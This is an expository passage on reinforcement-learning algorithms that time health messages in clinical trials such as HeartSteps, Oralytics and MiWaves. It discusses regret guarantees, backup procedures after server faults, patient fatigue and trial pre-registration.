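Most of the learners used with real patients decide when to send a message. An unwanted message does little harm, so these trials could let a learner experiment with less risk to patients than in a drug trial.

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages physical activity. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), its first trial sent suggestions at random, without a learner. The team used the results to choose variables, set a learner's prior distribution and build a simulator for testing it. The second trial used a form of Thompson sampling to decide, five times a day, whether to send a suggestion.

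*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports early results for eight people, who each wore an activity tracker for a week before the suggestions began. Once the suggestions began, seven of the eight walked more in the half hour after each decision, and the average rise was 125 steps. But there was no control group, so people may have walked more because they had joined a study or because the weather had improved, and eight people are too few to rule out chance.

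Ghosh, Kim and colleagues analysed data from 91 users in *Did we personalize?* (2023). They argue that a guarantee on regret is useful in theory but that nobody can verify it in practice, because regret compares the learner with the best policy, which is unknown. They add that a learner may have more regret than guaranteed in real use, for example because an assumption is false or the outcomes are too noisy.

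Ghosh and colleagues therefore ask whether the learner learned anything about its users. For one user, its estimates consistently favoured sending suggestions. This could reflect successful learning or luck, because the learner's random choices affect which data it collects. To check, they simulate the trial many times, running the same algorithm on users for whom the pattern does not exist. If equally striking patterns often appear, the original pattern is weak evidence of learning.

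This check is much weaker than the exploitation guarantee. After the trial, it can show that a learner has probably detected a real effect, but it sets no limit on how many bad choices the learner made during the trial.

### Reminders to brush

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. It works with an electric toothbrush that records how well they brush. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a pilot with ten people. The main trial followed, from September 2023 to July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Because of a data fault, only 72 were included in the analysis.

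Twice a day for 70 days, the learner decided whether to send each person a message before the usual time for brushing. It based each decision on the time of day, recent brushing, the number of recent messages and whether the person had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday it updated one shared model with everyone's data, because 140 decisions per person are too few to learn much about an individual.

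Trella and colleagues later simulated using a separate model for each person instead of a shared one. Average brushing time was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 seconds with separate models. They concluded that sharing was worthwhile, although it added only 0.3 seconds. For the quarter of people who brushed least, there was no clear difference.

They also applied the method of Ghosh and colleagues to 16 kinds of situation. The learner found real evidence that a message helps in the evening when someone has brushed poorly and received few messages. It also found that a message does not help in the morning when someone already brushes well and uses the app. In a third situation, a morning after poor brushing and several messages, chance could easily have produced the rise in the estimates during the trial, even though the rise looked like learning.

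These results concern what the algorithm had learned. The team had specified a separate analysis in advance to assess whether the app improved brushing.

### Could Oralytics have promised anything?

The exploitation guarantee would have covered none of the participants, because the learner never stopped experimenting. It assigned every message at random, and staff checked that the probabilities stayed within set limits. This randomness makes the data useful for designing the next trial. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* describes how a learner that keeps its regret low leaves worse data for later analysis, a conflict that Bubeck and colleagues proved for simpler problems.

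A learner that did stop would also have had only a weak guarantee. The 72 participants provided 10,080 decisions. If the 16 situations had been equally common and the learner had sent a message half the time in each, it would have had 315 outcomes with a message and 315 without in every situation. With δ = 0.05 shared among all 32 averages, the sample-size formula for the fixed plan gives 0.21 as the smallest tolerance the learner could have guaranteed, even after using the whole trial. If brushing times range from 0 to 180 seconds, that is 38 seconds, more than half of the average brushing time.

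A linear model would need less data if it were correct. But the formula also assumes that outcomes are independent, and 140 outcomes from one person are not. For example, someone who has received many messages may start to ignore them.

### What went wrong in practice?

The trials protected participants with backup procedures instead of a bound on the learner's errors. In Oralytics, the system sent each phone a new schedule every morning that covered all the remaining days. If the server failed, the phone followed the last schedule it had received. If the system could not build a schedule, it chose each message by a coin toss. If data were missing or damaged, the learner did not use them.

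All three procedures were used. The server went down for two days in November, affecting 23 people, and for two days in January, affecting 24. Including smaller faults, 109 of about 5,500 person-days were affected, or 2 per cent.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes further incidents in Oralytics and in MiWaves, a trial of an app for reducing cannabis use. Early in Oralytics, a program did not wait long enough for the new schedules, so some people received blank ones. In MiWaves, staff removed several fraudulent participants on the first day without updating the learner. Its list of participants no longer matched the real one, and one person received the choice meant for another. The team fixed this within a day.

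None of these events would count towards δ, because the proof of the guarantee assumes that the learner sees the right patient's context and that the patient receives the action the learner picks. In MiWaves, the person would have received somebody else's treatment even if the learner's estimates had been perfect.

The backup procedures can also conflict with the promise. Tossing a coin is a sensible backup for choosing a message, since it does little harm and keeps the data usable. For a drug, it would give half the affected patients the treatment that the learner already rates as worse. Staff would have to label these steps as exploration or use the standard drug.

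Trella and colleagues sort problems by severity. The most serious level includes a learner that sends far too many or too few messages, and probabilities outside their limits. Neither problem occurred in either trial. A list of possible failures, like a list of assumptions, can cover only what someone has thought of. The MiWaves team had to add low computer memory to the list during the trial, after it had twice caused crashes.

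Researchers plan similar safeguards for newer projects. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) prepares a learner for a coming trial called ADAPT. If a weekly update fails, the system will keep the last version that passed its checks. The paper compares candidate designs in 200 simulated trials of 75 people each. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) aims to make such simulations more realistic. Its model learns ordinary patterns of activity from about 1,500 people who wore trackers in a large US health study, then refines them with data from HeartSteps.

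### Advice that wears people out

Repeated messages raise a difficulty for the exploitation promise itself. The promise compares the expected rewards of today's actions, but today's advice can change how a patient responds tomorrow. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model this with a number x for a patient's current capacity to engage with treatment:

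$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,u_t+c\,d_t+w_t .$$

With a single treatment, u is 1 if the app recommends it today and d is 1 if the patient follows the recommendation. The number a is the share of today's capacity that carries over to tomorrow, b is the effect of receiving the recommendation, c is the effect of following it, and w is random variation. Following the recommendation may tire the patient or help form a habit, so c can be negative or positive. The patient follows it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(x+μ))), where μ depends on the treatment.

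Suppose a is 0.8, b is −0.5, and c, μ and w are zero. A fresh patient has x = 0 and exercises half of the time when prompted. If the app prompts her every day, x falls towards −2.5 and she exercises on about 8 days in 100. If it prompts her every other day, she recovers in between and exercises on about 12 days in 100.

Yet on any single day, she has some chance of exercising only if the learner asks. A learner that asks every day therefore chooses the best action at every step, as the guarantee defines it, but she completes a third fewer exercise sessions than she would with a learner that skips alternate days.

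Pulick and colleagues propose a learner, UCB-BOLD, that estimates these effects and plans ahead. They prove that its regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. A separate theorem bounds the errors in the estimated effects with high probability, for any method that chooses at random in a fixed share of its steps. Neither result guarantees that a particular recommendation will be close to the best.

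UCB-BOLD was tested on synthetic patients based on a trial that encouraged office workers to sit less. Planning ahead made little difference for some types of patient and a large difference for others. In its worst cases, UCB-BOLD's average regret was a third to a half of that of the next best method. This measure, called conditional value at risk, addresses the problem of the erratic learner more directly than expected regret does. However, the result is limited to simulated patients who behave as the model assumes.

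The theory also requires a complete daily record of the patient's capacity and compliance. Patients would report their capacity by answering daily questions on the phone. Those who are losing interest may be the most likely to skip these questions, but the learner needs their answers most.

### What must a trial settle in advance?

A learner that changes its own rule every week makes a trial harder to approve and interpret. The US National Institutes of Health require the trials they fund to register their design beforehand. Trella and colleagues explain that this includes any learning algorithm used in the treatment, and that changing the algorithm during the trial would make it hard for others to know what the participants received. The Oralytics team therefore registered the learning procedure and made it run without human intervention. The backup procedures served the same purpose, since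 staff would otherwise have had to improvise whenever a fault occurred.

The exploitation guarantee fits this requirement well. The hospital chooses δ and ε before the first patient, and the guarantee covers every rule the learner will produce, whereas an ordinary trial result applies only to the versions that ran during the trial. Someone asked to approve software that keeps changing could therefore examine the procedure once, instead of each new version.

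The guarantee does not control a trial's type I error rate. If two drugs are equally good, the learner satisfies the guarantee whichever one it chooses, because neither is worse. If a hospital then announced that the chosen drug was better, it would always be making a type I error.

Time-uniform intervals can meet both demands. If the hospital claims a difference only once the two drugs' intervals no longer overlap, the chance of ever making a false claim is at most δ. However, this requires a larger trial. For a difference of 0.1 between cure rates, a conventional trial with a single analysis at the end needs about 390 patients per drug for 80 per cent power, compared with 1,576 for the intervals to separate.

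A safety board, the independent group that watches over participants during a trial, reviews the harm that has occurred and the quality of the data, and it can respond to events that no proof covers. A bound on the learner's mistakes could help the board decide whether a run of bad outcomes is plausibly bad luck, but it could not detect a problem such as a server outage.
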